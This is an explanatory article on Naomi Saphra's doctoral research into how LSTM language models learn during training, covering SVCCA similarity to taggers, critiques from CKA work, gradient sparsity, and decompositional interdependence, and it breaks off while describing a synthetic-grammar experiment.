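# Naomi Saphra on how language models learn: the Edinburgh thesis and the interviews since

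## The question the thesis asks, and why Saphra chose it

Naomi Saphra is a computer scientist who studies how language models learn. A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or a missing one. ChatGPT runs on a very large language model, while Saphra's doctoral thesis, *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models* (2021), deals with much smaller ones. It argues that researchers can't explain why these networks handle language so well by studying only the trained network, and have to watch the training. "Training dynamics" means the way a network's behaviour and internal structure change as it trains, and also the study of those changes.

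Saphra recounts in EleutherAI's profile *Naomi Saphra* that she began her PhD at Johns Hopkins, followed her supervisor Adam Lopez to the University of Edinburgh, and worked with Kyunghyun Cho at New York University after graduating. In 2023 she joined the first group of research fellows at Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies intelligence in brains and machines. Her fellowship ended on 30 June 2026, and she became an assistant professor at Boston University the next day, as John announced in *Kempner Institute Celebrates Research Fellows Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian* (2026).

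Saphra has made her case in her thesis, her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), and the Information Bottleneck podcast episode *Training Is Nothing Like Learning with Naomi Saphra (Harvard)* (2026). *The Thesis Review*, Sean Welleck's podcast of interviews about PhD theses, lists no episode with her.

### How a language model learns

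One example sentence in the thesis is "The best philosophers in the agora are with Socrates." A language model reads the first six words and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It might give "is" 0.20 and "are" only 0.05 (these numbers are invented). The text continues with "are", so the error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of 0.05, about 3.0. The training program then works out how the loss would change if each weight, the strength of one connection between artificial neurons, rose slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The program moves each weight a tiny step in the direction that lowers the loss. Afterwards "are" might get 0.06, which lowers the loss to about 2.8. The program repeats this with new samples through many millions of words. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), "stochastic" because each step uses only a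 small random sample of the text.

The noun nearest to the missing verb is "agora", which is singular, so a model that relied on the nearest noun would choose "is". But the verb has to agree with "philosophers", so getting such sentences right in general takes something closer to grammar. No engineer writes the agreement rule into the network, and Saphra wants to know how the network learns this rule, or whatever it uses instead.

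One complete training of a model is called a training run. The weights start at random values, and a random number called the seed determines those values and the order of the data, so two runs on the same text with different seeds produce somewhat different models. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in the run. Studying training requires checkpoints from throughout the run, which are hard to get for commercial models. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that allow some access to a model's internals rarely release these checkpoints, and that access to more than one run of a large model is rarer still. She avoided this problem in her thesis by training her own models.

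Those models are LSTMs, or long short-term memory networks. An LSTM reads text word by word and carries two lists of numbers from each word to the next: a memory $c_t$ and an output $h_t$. At each word it computes three gates, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, from the current word and the previous output. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory survives. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much new material $\tilde{c}_t$ enters, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the memory shows in the output:

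$$c_t = f_t \cdot c_{t-1} + i_t \cdot \tilde{c}_t \qquad\qquad h_t = o_t \cdot \tanh(c_t)$$

These products multiply the lists number by number. So one slot of the memory could, in principle, record that the subject is plural and keep that information while the model reads "in the agora", if its forget gate stays near 1 and its input gate near 0. A final layer turns $h_t$ into probabilities for the next word. The numbers in $h_t$ together form the model's representation of the current word in its context.

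Researchers have to check whether a real LSTM's memory is that tidy. This is part of interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal structure.

### The claim about training

For a long time the usual language model was an n-gram model, a table of short word sequences ("example sentence", "silly example sentence") and how often each occurred in the training text. Hardly anyone would have credited such a table with knowing syntax. Researchers regularly credit neural networks with it, and they have some evidence. In work by Gulordava and colleagues (2018), which Saphra cites, LSTMs preferred "complains" to "complain" after "the philosopher the Greeks like", although "Greeks" is the nearer noun.

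Findings like this led researchers to study the models' internals. Some trained small classifiers to predict a word's part of speech from its representation. Others measured whether words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical tree also have similar representations, or looked at which earlier words a model weights most heavily. Saphra objects that all of these studies examined models after training had ended. They could show that grammatical information was present, but not why training to predict words had put it there.

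Meanwhile, other researchers were studying training itself, mostly without interest in grammar. Saphra described both lines of work in the announcement for *Learning Dynamics of LSTM Language Models*, a talk she gave as a PhD student, and joined them in one question: "How does training impose bias towards linguistic structure?"

"Bias" here means inductive bias, the assumptions that a learning procedure brings to its data. Any finite text is compatible with many rules. Following Geirhos and colleagues (2020), Saphra lists four things that influence which one a model learns: the network's architecture, the data, the objective (here, low loss on the next word) and the optimisation procedure. People who study finished models are most likely to overlook the optimisation procedure, and two results that Saphra cites show why it matters.

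One example concerns word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed list of numbers. Levy and Goldberg (2014) showed that directly factorising a matrix could optimise a mathematically equivalent objective. The direct method should therefore have performed as well as word2vec, but it did not. Saphra says the gap is "likely" due to the optimiser.

The other result is cleaner, because it is a theorem. Saxe and colleagues (2019) studied linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Two such layers in a row can compute nothing that one layer cannot, since the product of two matrices is just another matrix. Yet the second layer changes how gradient descent moves. It speeds up learning along the strongest patterns in the data, such as the split between plants and animals, and plays down oddities like the penguin, a bird that swims and does not fly. A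 list of the functions each network could represent would show no difference between them at all. The difference is in the learning. (Real language models are far from linear, of course, so the theorem shows that such an effect is possible, and says little about its size in an LSTM.)

I don't think it quite follows that one "must" analyse training, as Saphra puts it, if the aim is only to find out which bias a model has. The thesis itself describes an experiment that does this without examining any intermediate checkpoints. McCoy and colleagues (2020) trained networks to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules equally well: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. They then tested the networks on sentences for which the rules produce different questions, like "Philosophers who don't live in barrels do dislike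 Cynics". A network that starts its question with "Do philosophers who don't live in barrels" has learned the grammatical rule, and one that starts with "Don't philosophers who live in barrels" has learned the other.

An experiment like that doesn't show when the preference formed or what the network built it from. Saphra's claim is much stronger when applied to those two questions.

Saphra concedes that she mostly treats the learning process as a whole. Engineers choose an architecture, an optimiser and an objective to suit one another and the data, so their effects are hard to separate. A pattern in her LSTMs could therefore come partly from any of the four.

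### Why language

When Saphra wrote, research on training dynamics focused mainly on computer vision. She searched the papers of ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that 541 referred to the main vision conference and 169 to the Association for Computational Linguistics or its sister conferences. MNIST, a small collection of images that researchers use for quick tests, appeared in 264 papers, while comparable text collections appeared in 16. These keyword counts are crude and cover all of machine learning. Her remark that all the pre-2020 work on training dynamics in her survey chapter dealt mainly with images is stronger evidence.

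Saphra chose language partly because its structure is already labelled. Linguists have spent generations working out parts of speech, grammatical trees and categories of meaning, and large collections of text have such a label on every word. Images have nested structure too (eyes and a mouth make a face, and a face and a body make a cow), but a researcher has to extract it from the pixels. With text, a researcher can take any checkpoint and examine how the model's treatment of a word relates to a known property of that word. Saphra does this in all three of her studies. She compares language models with networks that predict the labels, using a similarity score called SVCCA. She also measures how few neurons a word's representation depends on, and how far the treatment of one word depends on another.

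She also argues that computer vision has always depended on language more than it seemed to. The categories in image collections come from the words people have. English has a name for every breed of dog but none for different packs of wolves, so image classifiers learn to tell breeds apart.

However, the labels are linguists' categories. A network might predict words very well in a way that doesn't match them, and a researcher who measures only nouns and verbs would miss it.

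### Children and networks

Linguists have argued for decades about whether people are born with a bias towards linguistic structure or learn language as they would any other set of rules. Watching an adult read a sentence does not settle this, so linguists turn to developmental linguistics, the study of how children acquire language. Saphra applies the same reasoning to language models, studying how they learn to find out what biases they have.

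She borrows very little else. She doesn't claim that a network is a model of the human mind, and she avoids using the methods of child studies. Her survey includes an example that suggests why this caution is sensible. Children often go through what psychologists call a U-shaped curve, in which they first memorise "ran", then learn the general rule and say "runned", then relearn the exception. Kirov and Cotterell (2018) reported the same curve in a neural network learning English verbs. Corkery and colleagues (2019) looked at more training runs and found that the curve was an anomaly, so the network's likeness to children had depended largely on the random seed.

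Saphra went further on The Information Bottleneck in March 2026, arguing that training is nothing like human learning. According to a listener's notes on the episode (aadimnepal, 2026, *The Information Bottleneck*), part of the reason is tokenization, the step that cuts text into chunks before a model receives it. A model that receives chunks instead of letters can miscount the Rs in "blueberry", a task that is easy for a child who can spell. So what is hard for people is a poor guide to what is hard for models. Other researchers, such as Trott, are more relaxed about the comparison. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott also wants a science of language models to include their training, and he appeals directly to developmental psychology and its milestones. Since the thesis, Saphra has preferred to compare training with evolution.

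Saphra loses little by giving up the likeness to children, because researchers can run experiments on a network that they could not run on a child. They can read every activation (the output of each artificial neuron) at every word, along with every weight and gradient, while brain imaging gives only a rough picture of activity by region. They can also change how a network is trained and then train it again from scratch, which is impossible with a child. For example, Ravfogel and colleagues (2019) trained networks on versions of English with a different word order or explicit case endings, and compared how well each network learned verb agreement.

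### How Saphra came to the question

Saphra's interest goes back to an undergraduate project at Carnegie Mellon, in which she trained neural networks on text from social media. The networks struggled with the informal, highly varied text. She told Quanta Magazine that the natural remedy is to start with something more regular, like the *Wall Street Journal*, and switch to the messy text once the model has learned the structure. But she found that an easy task early in training is "poison when you try to scale up". She explains that networks drift towards easy solutions anyway. If the early data let a network settle on one, it starts memorising everything that does not fit as an exception, which can make it worse on new inputs later.

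This recollection comes without figures. The closest controlled experiment in the thesis is from vision. Achille and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on blurred pictures first and sharp ones afterwards. Even after long training on the sharp pictures, the networks kept failing on them, while still doing well on blurred ones. The experimenters compared this to critical periods in animals. Kittens, for example, never develop normal vision if goggles restrict their view early in life. Saphra noted that nobody had yet found a particular critical period of this kind in language models. In the same interview, she said that the early steps of training sometimes matter a great deal, and that sometimes one expects them to matter and they don't.

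She told EleutherAI that she moved from social media text to domain adaptation, which means getting a model that learned from one kind of text to work on another. She then turned to curriculum learning, the study of what order to present training examples in, and later to training dynamics. This progression follows fairly directly from the *Wall Street Journal* problem.

Saphra also had a practical reason. Early in her PhD she lost the ability to type and had to learn to dictate her code, which was much slower. She could not expect to publish faster than people who typed, so she looked for questions that interested her and that others were not yet asking. She told Quanta Magazine that the training dynamics of neural language models was a "weird topic nobody was really interested in at the time". In 2019 she and Lopez published their first paper on the topic, which they could present as the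 first study of how neural language models learn over the course of training.

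## Comparing representations during training with SVCCA

To follow a language model through training, Saphra needed to know whether its representations were becoming more like those of a network that had learned, for example, parts of speech. Comparing the two networks' activations neuron by neuron on the same text doesn't work, because when networks start from different weights, a pattern in neuron 5 of one may appear in neuron 212 of the other or be spread across thirty neurons.

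In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) proposed singular vector canonical correlation analysis as a way round this. They describe each neuron by its outputs over a whole dataset, then look for directions, which are weighted sums of neurons (for instance, 0.7 times neuron 5 minus 0.2 times neuron 9). In a small demonstration, they trained two networks on the same task from different random starts. The most active neurons in the two networks looked quite different, but the best-matching directions were almost identical.

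### How the score works

Suppose one layer has $d_A$ neurons and the other has $d_B$. The researcher runs both networks on the same $N$-word text and records the layers' activations in tables $A$ and $B$, with a row for each word and a column for each neuron. The researcher then subtracts each column's average so that every column has a mean of zero.

Next comes singular value decomposition, which rewrites each table as a product:

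$$A = U_A S_A V_A^\top$$

The columns of $U_A$ are patterns across the $N$ words, and the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ on the diagonal of $S_A$ give the strength of each pattern. The researcher keeps just enough of the strongest patterns to account for 99% of the variance,

$$\frac{s_1^2 + \dots + s_k^2}{s_1^2 + \dots + s_{d_A}^2} \ge 0.99$$

and discards the rest, which are mostly noise. The same treatment of $B$ leaves two smaller tables, $A'$ and $B'$.

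Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then looks for a direction $u$ in $A'$ and a direction $v$ in $B'$ whose values over the $N$ words correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho = \frac{u^\top K_{AB}\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top K_{AA}\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top K_{BB}\, v}}$$

Here $K_{AB}$ holds the covariances between the columns of the two tables, and $K_{AA}$ and $K_{BB}$ hold those within each table. Saphra derives the solution in her thesis. Doubling $u$ or $v$ leaves $\rho$ unchanged, so one can fix both terms under the roots at 1 and maximise the numerator alone. That turns the search into a generalised eigenvector problem, which works out as

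$$K_{AB} K_{BB}^{-1} K_{BA}\, u = \rho^2 K_{AA}\, u$$

Its solutions supply the best pair of directions, then the best pair uncorrelated with those already found, and so on. The SVCCA score is the average correlation over all $m$ pairs, where $m$ is the number of directions in the smaller table:

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i$$

In an invented example, a language model at an early checkpoint and a part-of-speech tagger share three pairs of directions, with correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so the score is their mean, 0.6. At a later checkpoint the correlations are 0.95, 0.8 and 0.65, and the score is 0.8. The language model's representations have become more similar to the tagger's, and most of the increase came from the weakest pair.

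### The language model and the taggers

In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2019) trained a two-layer LSTM on 227 million words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 20,000. They trained the model for 50 epochs, or complete passes through the text, and examined it after each one.

Saphra and Lopez also trained taggers, one-layer LSTMs that predict a label for the next word instead of the word itself. After "These cats", the language model should predict "live" and the part-of-speech tagger should predict "verb". Semantic tags group words more by meaning, so a comma that stands for "and" gets a different tag from one that stands for "or". The topic tagger predicted the Wikipedia article the words came from, out of the 100 longest. For comparison, they trained some taggers to label the word just read and others on randomly shuffled labels.

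| Labels | Number of labels | Accuracy, next word | Accuracy, current word | Accuracy, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 17 | 50% | 93% | 21% |
| Part of speech, fine | 36 | 51% | 95% | 14% |
| Semantic, coarse | 14 | 55% | 91% | 22% |
| Semantic, fine | 67 | 50% | 88% | 17% |
| Topic | 100 | 36% | 37% | 5% |

The usual tool for this kind of question was a diagnostic classifier, a small classifier that predicts labels from the model's representations. Saphra and Lopez tried it, but the results stayed nearly flat during training, even though the language model's loss fell and its representations changed a good deal. They concluded that diagnostic classifiers are no use for studying learning dynamics. The method was also slow because each checkpoint needed new classifiers, so those experiments took days, while the SVCCA ones took hours.

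Another possible explanation for the flat lines is that the model already held about as much part-of-speech information as it ever would by the end of the first epoch, which is roughly 160,000 weight updates at the paper's batch size. Later training may only have rearranged that information. If so, both measures would be correct even though a classifier's accuracy stayed level while an SVCCA score changed.

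SVCCA scores range from 0 to 1, but two language models that differed only in their random starting weights scored about 0.64, so Saphra and Lopez didn't expect any tagger to score higher. They used the taggers with shuffled labels as a lower baseline. That baseline was well above zero in places, probably because both networks read the same sentences and the structure of the input shapes the representations whatever the output is.

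### What moved during training

In the recurrent layers, which carry context from word to word, the language model was most similar to the coarse part-of-speech tagger and less similar to the semantic taggers. Its similarity to the topic tagger was lowest and took longest to settle, which is the basis for the paper's main claim that the model learns part of speech earlier than topic.

Oddly, the language model was less similar to the real topic tagger than to one with shuffled topic labels. Saphra and Lopez infer that early in training the model has discarded the context it would need to identify a topic, which depends on a passage's general vocabulary. Similarity to the real tagger then rose, they suggest, because the LSTM was getting better at remembering nouns and other content words over long distances. This fits earlier work by Khandelwal and colleagues (2018) on what trained LSTMs remember.

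In the lower recurrent layer, similarity to every tagger first fell and then rose. The embedding layer, which gives each word the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, instead started out very similar to the taggers' embedding layers and drifted away from them. The paper explains that some simple properties of words help with any language task, so every network learns them first and later adapts its embeddings to its own task. Even so, the embeddings stayed much more alike across tasks than the recurrent layers did. Saphra adds in the thesis that this similarity may be why engineers can use embeddings from one task to start training on another.

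The experiment didn't establish why the model learns part of speech first. The model might use syntax as scaffolding for meaning. Or learning part of speech might reduce the loss so easily that it slows the learning of rarer and more ambiguous features, an effect called gradient starvation. Saphra and Lopez found the scaffolding explanation tempting but didn't decide between the two.

In the original SVCCA work, Raghu and colleagues found that the layers nearest the input reach their final form first. In Saphra and Lopez's LSTM, however, the upper layer did so slightly before the lower one. Saphra and Lopez attributed the difference to their much larger training set.

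### What a high score can and can't establish

A high SVCCA score means that two sets of representations share linear structure, but not that the language model uses that structure to predict words. Saphra and Lopez raise this objection to diagnostic classifiers, citing translation systems whose internal activations indicated the correct tense of a verb while the output had the wrong one. The same objection applies to their own method. To find out whether the model uses the shared structure, a researcher would have to alter the shared directions and see whether the model's predictions changed.

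Saphra concedes in the thesis that no theory guarantees that two layers with the same role will be linearly similar, but she relies on the fact that they usually are. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, a 2020 paper she cites for this, applied SVCCA and other measures to several language models and found that related architectures produce similar representations. She also says that nobody had yet shown whether language models predict words better when they more closely resemble a tagger, and she calls that result essential.

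CCA can also find perfect correlations for purely mathematical reasons, whatever the networks have learned. If a network has two neurons and is tested on three words, some weighted sum of the neurons' centred activations can reproduce any centred pattern over those words, unless one neuron's values are a multiple of the other's. The same is true of the other network, so CCA finds a perfect match. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved the general version in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. A score that is unchanged by every invertible linear mixing of a layer's neurons can't distinguish representations once the neurons match or outnumber the data points. SVCCA avoids this problem in part by dropping weak directions. Saphra and Lopez also avoided it because their test text had 191,000 words, far more than the number of neurons in an LSTM layer of that kind.

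Kornblith and colleagues had a further objection that more data doesn't fix. SVCCA gives every direction it keeps an equal vote, however little of the activity that direction carries. Yet gradient descent tends to learn along the strongest directions first, and those are also the ones that differently seeded networks share. They proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. For centred tables $X$ and $Y$, its linear form is

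$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a table. This amounts to asking, for every pair of words, how similar one network's representations of them are, and then whether the other network's similarities follow the same pattern. It also weights each direction by its variance. In the invented example, suppose the three early pairs were each network's main directions and carried 70%, 20% and 10% of the variance. CKA would be about 0.76, against 0.6 for SVCCA, because the strong pair with a correlation of 0.9 would dominate.

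Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network, according to each measure, was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time, while SVCCA was right 9.9% of the time with average correlations and 15.1% with squared ones. Projection-weighted CCA was right 11.1% of the time. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) had introduced it as a revision of SVCCA designed to give more weight to important directions.

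There is reason to doubt that these figures apply to LSTMs, though they would seriously undermine the 2019 study if they did. On Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, all the measures passed the same test to some degree. Saphra and Lopez also ran a rough version of the test and found that a layer of their LSTM was more similar to the same layer in a model trained from a different random seed than to other layers in its own model. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives further reason for doubt, since it found that SVCCA and CKA both grouped recurrent networks by architecture.

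### CKA's own faults, and the comparisons since

CKA is not always a safe replacement. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reported that CKA and CCA were often poor at detecting changes that affect what a network does, while orthogonal Procrustes did consistently well. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one set of representations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance.

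Too little data can distort CKA in either direction. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that CKA can show similarity that isn't there when there are many neurons relative to data points. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that a popular CKA estimator can give very low values for perfectly aligned representations if the researcher samples only some of the inputs and neurons, and it offers a corrected estimator. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) states that CKA has no unbiased estimator and proposes a measure that doesn't rescale the representations. Sampling neurons is mainly a concern for people who record from brains, since anyone with a copy of an LSTM can read every neuron.

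The broadest comparison is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark whose current version includes the 2025 language model SmolLM2. It compares 24 measures on six tests, such as whether a measure can distinguish models that learned from correct labels from models that memorised random ones. No measure did best everywhere. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. For language models, *ReSi* recommends CKA or the related measure distance correlation, and it rates CCA-type measures as weaker overall.

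The detailed results are more favorable to SVCCA than that ranking suggests. In Klabunde and colleagues' example for BERT, a Transformer language model, SVCCA and CKA score within 0.05 of each other on five of the six tests. On the sixth, which checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart, CKA scores 0.96 and SVCCA 0.64. None of the tests follows a model through training, so the benchmark can't show which measure is best for Saphra's purpose.

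Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, argue that researchers have worried too much about which similarity measure to use and too little about which data to compare. They compared 27 representations of speech with the known acoustic layout of vowels in fifteen languages, using CKA, Procrustes and a measure based on pairwise distances. All three ranked the representations similarly, although they agreed less when untrained networks were excluded. Changing which vowels were included mattered far more, moving the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, when the gap itself was only 0.0545. They recommend reporting exactly what a comparison includes and varying the rule for inclusion.

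Researchers still use SVCCA. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) studies large language models with a variant that adds up transformed correlations instead of averaging them.

### Which of the 2019 findings depend on the measure

The lead of coarse part of speech depends on which word Saphra and Lopez trained the taggers to label. When they switched to taggers that label the current word, similarity to the coarse part-of-speech tagger dropped sharply and the fine-grained one scored highest. Khaous and Wisniewski describe this kind of sensitivity. The taggers also learned from different texts. Coarse part of speech and topic used Wikipedia articles from the language model's own training data, while the other three used a separate collection, so some of the gap between coarse part of speech and the semantic tags could come from the text. Testing on that separate collection raised the scores but left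 the shapes of the curves much the same.

The order of part of speech and topic is better founded, because the two shared a corpus, but a different method shows less of a gap between them. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on BERT checkpoints from five seeds, with extra checkpoints from the first 20,000 of 2 million steps. Part of speech and topic both passed 90% of their final score within about 10,000 steps. This doesn't refute the LSTM result, because the study used a different architecture and took its topics from newsgroup posts. But it suggests that "learned earlier" in the 2019 paper means that the model's representations came to resemble the tagger's earlier, which is a narrower claim than that the information became available earlier. There is stronger support for the broader pattern that syntax comes early. Müller-Eberstein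 and colleagues' own results agree with it, and they cite two other studies of Transformers in which syntax improved faster than world knowledge or reasoning.

The drift of the embedding layers is the finding most vulnerable to Kornblith and colleagues' objection. SVCCA counts all the retained directions equally, so its score would fall if many minor directions became specialised, even if the few strongest stayed the same. CKA might then show hardly any drift. The dip in the lower recurrent layer is open to the same objection. Running both measures on the same checkpoints would resolve the question directly.

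## How LSTMs come to concentrate and combine word meanings

An SVCCA score summarizes a whole layer in one number, so it can't show how many neurons matter for a particular word or how the LSTM combines one word with the next. To address these questions, Saphra and Lopez measured in one further study how far the model concentrates a word on a few neurons. In a separate study, they measured how much the model's treatment of one word depends on another word, and tested whether LSTMs learn long patterns by building on short ones.

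### How few neurons a word depends on

A list of numbers is sparse if a few large entries account for most of it and the rest are close to zero. Saphra and Lopez (2019), in *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models*, measured this with the ratio

$$\chi(v) = \frac{\lVert v\rVert_2}{\lVert v\rVert_1}$$

The numerator is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the denominator is the sum of their absolute values. The list (1, 0) scores 1, and (1, 1) scores 0.71. If $k$ neurons are equally active and the rest are inactive, the score is $1/\sqrt{k}$. A layer of 200 neurons, the size Saphra and Lopez used, can therefore score anything from 0.07, when all the neurons are equally active, to 1, when only one is active.

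They applied the measure to activations and to gradients. Sparse activations mean that a few neurons carry most of the representation. The gradients here are the slopes of the loss with respect to each neuron's output, which the training program computes using the actual next word. If a gradient is sparse, the program attributes most of the error to a few neurons.

Saphra and Lopez tracked a two-layer LSTM over 50 epochs of training on the same amount of Wikipedia text as in the SVCCA study. In the top layer, the gradient for a target word (the word the model should have predicted) became sparser during training, and it was sparser for common words than for rare ones. The sparsity of that layer's activations showed no such link with the target word's frequency. Common input words (words the model had just read) did come to have sparser activations, first in the lower recurrent layer and later,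 more strongly, in the embedding layer. The sparsity of input words' gradients never became significantly correlated with frequency.

The thesis abstract summarizes this by stating that word representations are focused on "just a few neurons late in training". That is more definite than the results. Saphra and Lopez plot sparsity scores and their correlations with word frequency, but they don't convert the scores into a number of neurons, and the trend applies mainly to common words.

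Saphra and Lopez also compared function words, such as "the" and "of", with content words, such as nouns and verbs. Gradients for common function words were highly concentrated early in training and soon levelled off, while those for common content words kept getting more concentrated throughout. Function words are more frequent, so Saphra and Lopez repeated the comparison on 120 words of each kind with similar average frequencies, and function words' gradients were still more concentrated. Their explanation is that function words are reliable signs of sentence structure and shape the network early, while content words matter more once the model has learned parts of speech. They didn't test this explanation, but it would fit the early similarity to part-of-speech taggers in the SVCCA study.

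Saphra and Lopez suggest that common words may have sparse gradients because a few specialised neurons handle them, or because they depend mostly on the last few words of context. They don't choose between these explanations. If the gradients were sparse because the model had already learned most of what it needs to know about common words, and most neurons therefore needed little correction, the total size of the gradient should fall sharply as words get more common. It hardly falls (the correlation is never stronger than −0.1).

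A more ambitious interpretation is the information bottleneck hypothesis, a disputed theory that networks first learn to represent their inputs and later discard whatever doesn't help with the output. The activations for common input words began to get sparser when the optimiser first reduced its step size, and Saphra and Lopez thought this might be the start of the discarding phase. But because the two changes coincided, it is hard to tell whether such a phase had begun or the smaller steps had directly caused the sparsity.

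Gradients are also an imperfect guide to where learning happens. In her commentary on the paper, Saphra cites Lan and colleagues (2019), who calculated how much each weight's actual movement contributed to the fall in loss. They found that only a little over half of the weights helped reduce the loss at any step. A sparse gradient shows where the program assigns the error, but the improvement may come from elsewhere.

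### Splitting an LSTM's output between words

When an LSTM has processed the sentence "Either Socrates is mortal or not" up to "mortal", it is hard to measure how much "Either" contributes to its prediction of "or". The LSTM's gates squash sums into a range between 0 and 1 and then multiply the results, so the words' contributions become entangled. They would be easy to separate if the LSTM just added its words together.

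Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, started from contextual decomposition, a method by Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018). It goes through the sentence keeping two running lists where the LSTM keeps one. One list holds what comes only from a chosen set of words. The other holds everything else, including the effects of the chosen words interacting with the rest:

$$h^t \approx h^t_{\text{chosen}} + h^t_{\text{rest}}$$

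The difficult step is dividing up a gate. Suppose the chosen words contribute $y_1$ to the sum inside it, and the others contribute $y_2$. The share of $y_1$ is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\sigma(y_1)-\sigma(0)) + (\sigma(y_1+y_2)-\sigma(y_2))\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the squashing function. (The paper prints $\sigma(y_1)$ as the last term. This must be a slip, because both parts would then always get equal shares.) With $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 2$, the gate rises from 0.50 to 0.95, and the method credits 0.15 of the rise to the chosen words and 0.30 to the others. This kind of average is called a Shapley value and comes from game theory, where it divides a prize among players who won it together.

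A researcher can then pass the chosen words' part through the final layer by itself and see what probability "Either" alone gives to "or".

### Decompositional interdependence

Saphra and Lopez used the method to measure what is left over when they add two contributions together. For two separate words or groups of words $A$ and $B$, decompositional interdependence (DI) is

$$DI^t(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h^t_{A\cup B} - (h^t_A + h^t_B)\rVert_2}{\lVert h^t_{A\cup B}\rVert_2}$$

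Here $h^t_A$ is the contribution of $A$ alone and $h^t_{A\cup B}$ is the contribution of $A$ and $B$ chosen together. If the separate contributions of $A$ and $B$ add up to the joint one, DI is 0. The more the joint contribution differs from that sum, the higher DI is.

One of the paper's examples is "Socrates asked the student trick questions". In the sentence's grammatical tree, "trick" is one link from "questions". "Student" and "trick" are also neighbours in the sentence, but they are three links apart in the tree, because the path between them runs through "asked" and "questions". In an LSTM with only two neurons, "trick" might contribute (1, 1), "questions" (2, 1), and the pair together (3, 4). The separate parts add up to (3, 2), which leaves (0, 2) unexplained. DI is the length of that remainder, 2, divided by the length of the joint contribution, 5, which gives 0.4. If the separate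 parts for "student" and "trick" added up to (3, 3.5) and their joint contribution was also (3, 4), their DI would be 0.1. An LSTM that combines meanings along grammatical lines should likewise show a higher DI for "trick" and "questions" than for "student" and "trick".

To see whether a real one does, Saphra and Lopez trained a one-layer LSTM with 400 neurons on Wikipedia text and computed DI on English sentences with labelled trees. Distance in the sentence had the strongest influence, with closer words interacting more, so they compared only pairs the same number of words apart. They also separated function words from content words, because a predictable word might interact differently from an unpredictable one. Within these groups, average DI broadly fell as the distance in the tree grew, and the pattern was clearer for words further apart in the sentence. This result is notable because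 nothing in the LSTM's design refers to grammatical trees, but it comes from one small model and one language.

DI also depends on how contextual decomposition assigns credit. The two parts add up to the real output almost exactly, with a relative error below 0.00001, but that doesn't prove the split is right. Saphra and Lopez point out that changing the other words in a sentence can alter the part that supposedly belongs to the chosen words. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) gives further reason for care. It compared several interaction measures on networks that had learned an artificial grammar perfectly, and only some of the measures, in specific configurations, recovered the rules.

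### A rule with a phrase inside it

The English experiment used a fully trained LSTM, so it can't show how the model came to combine words in this way. The SVCCA study had found that the LSTM learned part of speech before topic, that is, local patterns before distant ones. One explanation, the bottom-up hypothesis, is that the LSTM builds the distant patterns out of the local ones. Another is that distant patterns are rarer and less regular in real text. To distinguish between these explanations, Saphra and Lopez made artificial text in which they controlled how often everything occurred.

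They generated a million symbols at random from a vocabulary of 1,000. Into this they inserted 1,000 examples of a rule: after the symbol α, exactly $k$ other symbols follow, and then comes ω. With $k = 3$, a stretch of text might be

$$\dots\ 139\quad 881\quad \alpha\quad 424\quad 363\quad 677\quad \omega\quad 685\ \dots$$

α stands in for "either" and ω for "or". Saphra and Lopez call the symbols in between the scaffold. They drew the scaffolds from 100 fixed phrases, so each phrase appeared ten times inside the rule.

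In the unfamiliar version, the phrases never occurred outside the rule. In the familiar version, each phrase also occurred 1,000 times outside it, often enough for the LSTM to memorise the phrase. The LSTM was therefore trained on the phrases and the rule together, not on the phrases first. The two versions differ in more than the scaffolds, though. With phrases of eight symbols, the 100,000 extra occurrences would take up 800,000 symbols, so most of the familiar text would consist of memorised phrases.

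Saphra and Lopez trained one-layer LSTMs with 200 neurons on each version. The models had to learn to predict ω in the right place. The researchers tested them once with the training phrases between α and ω and once with random symbols there.

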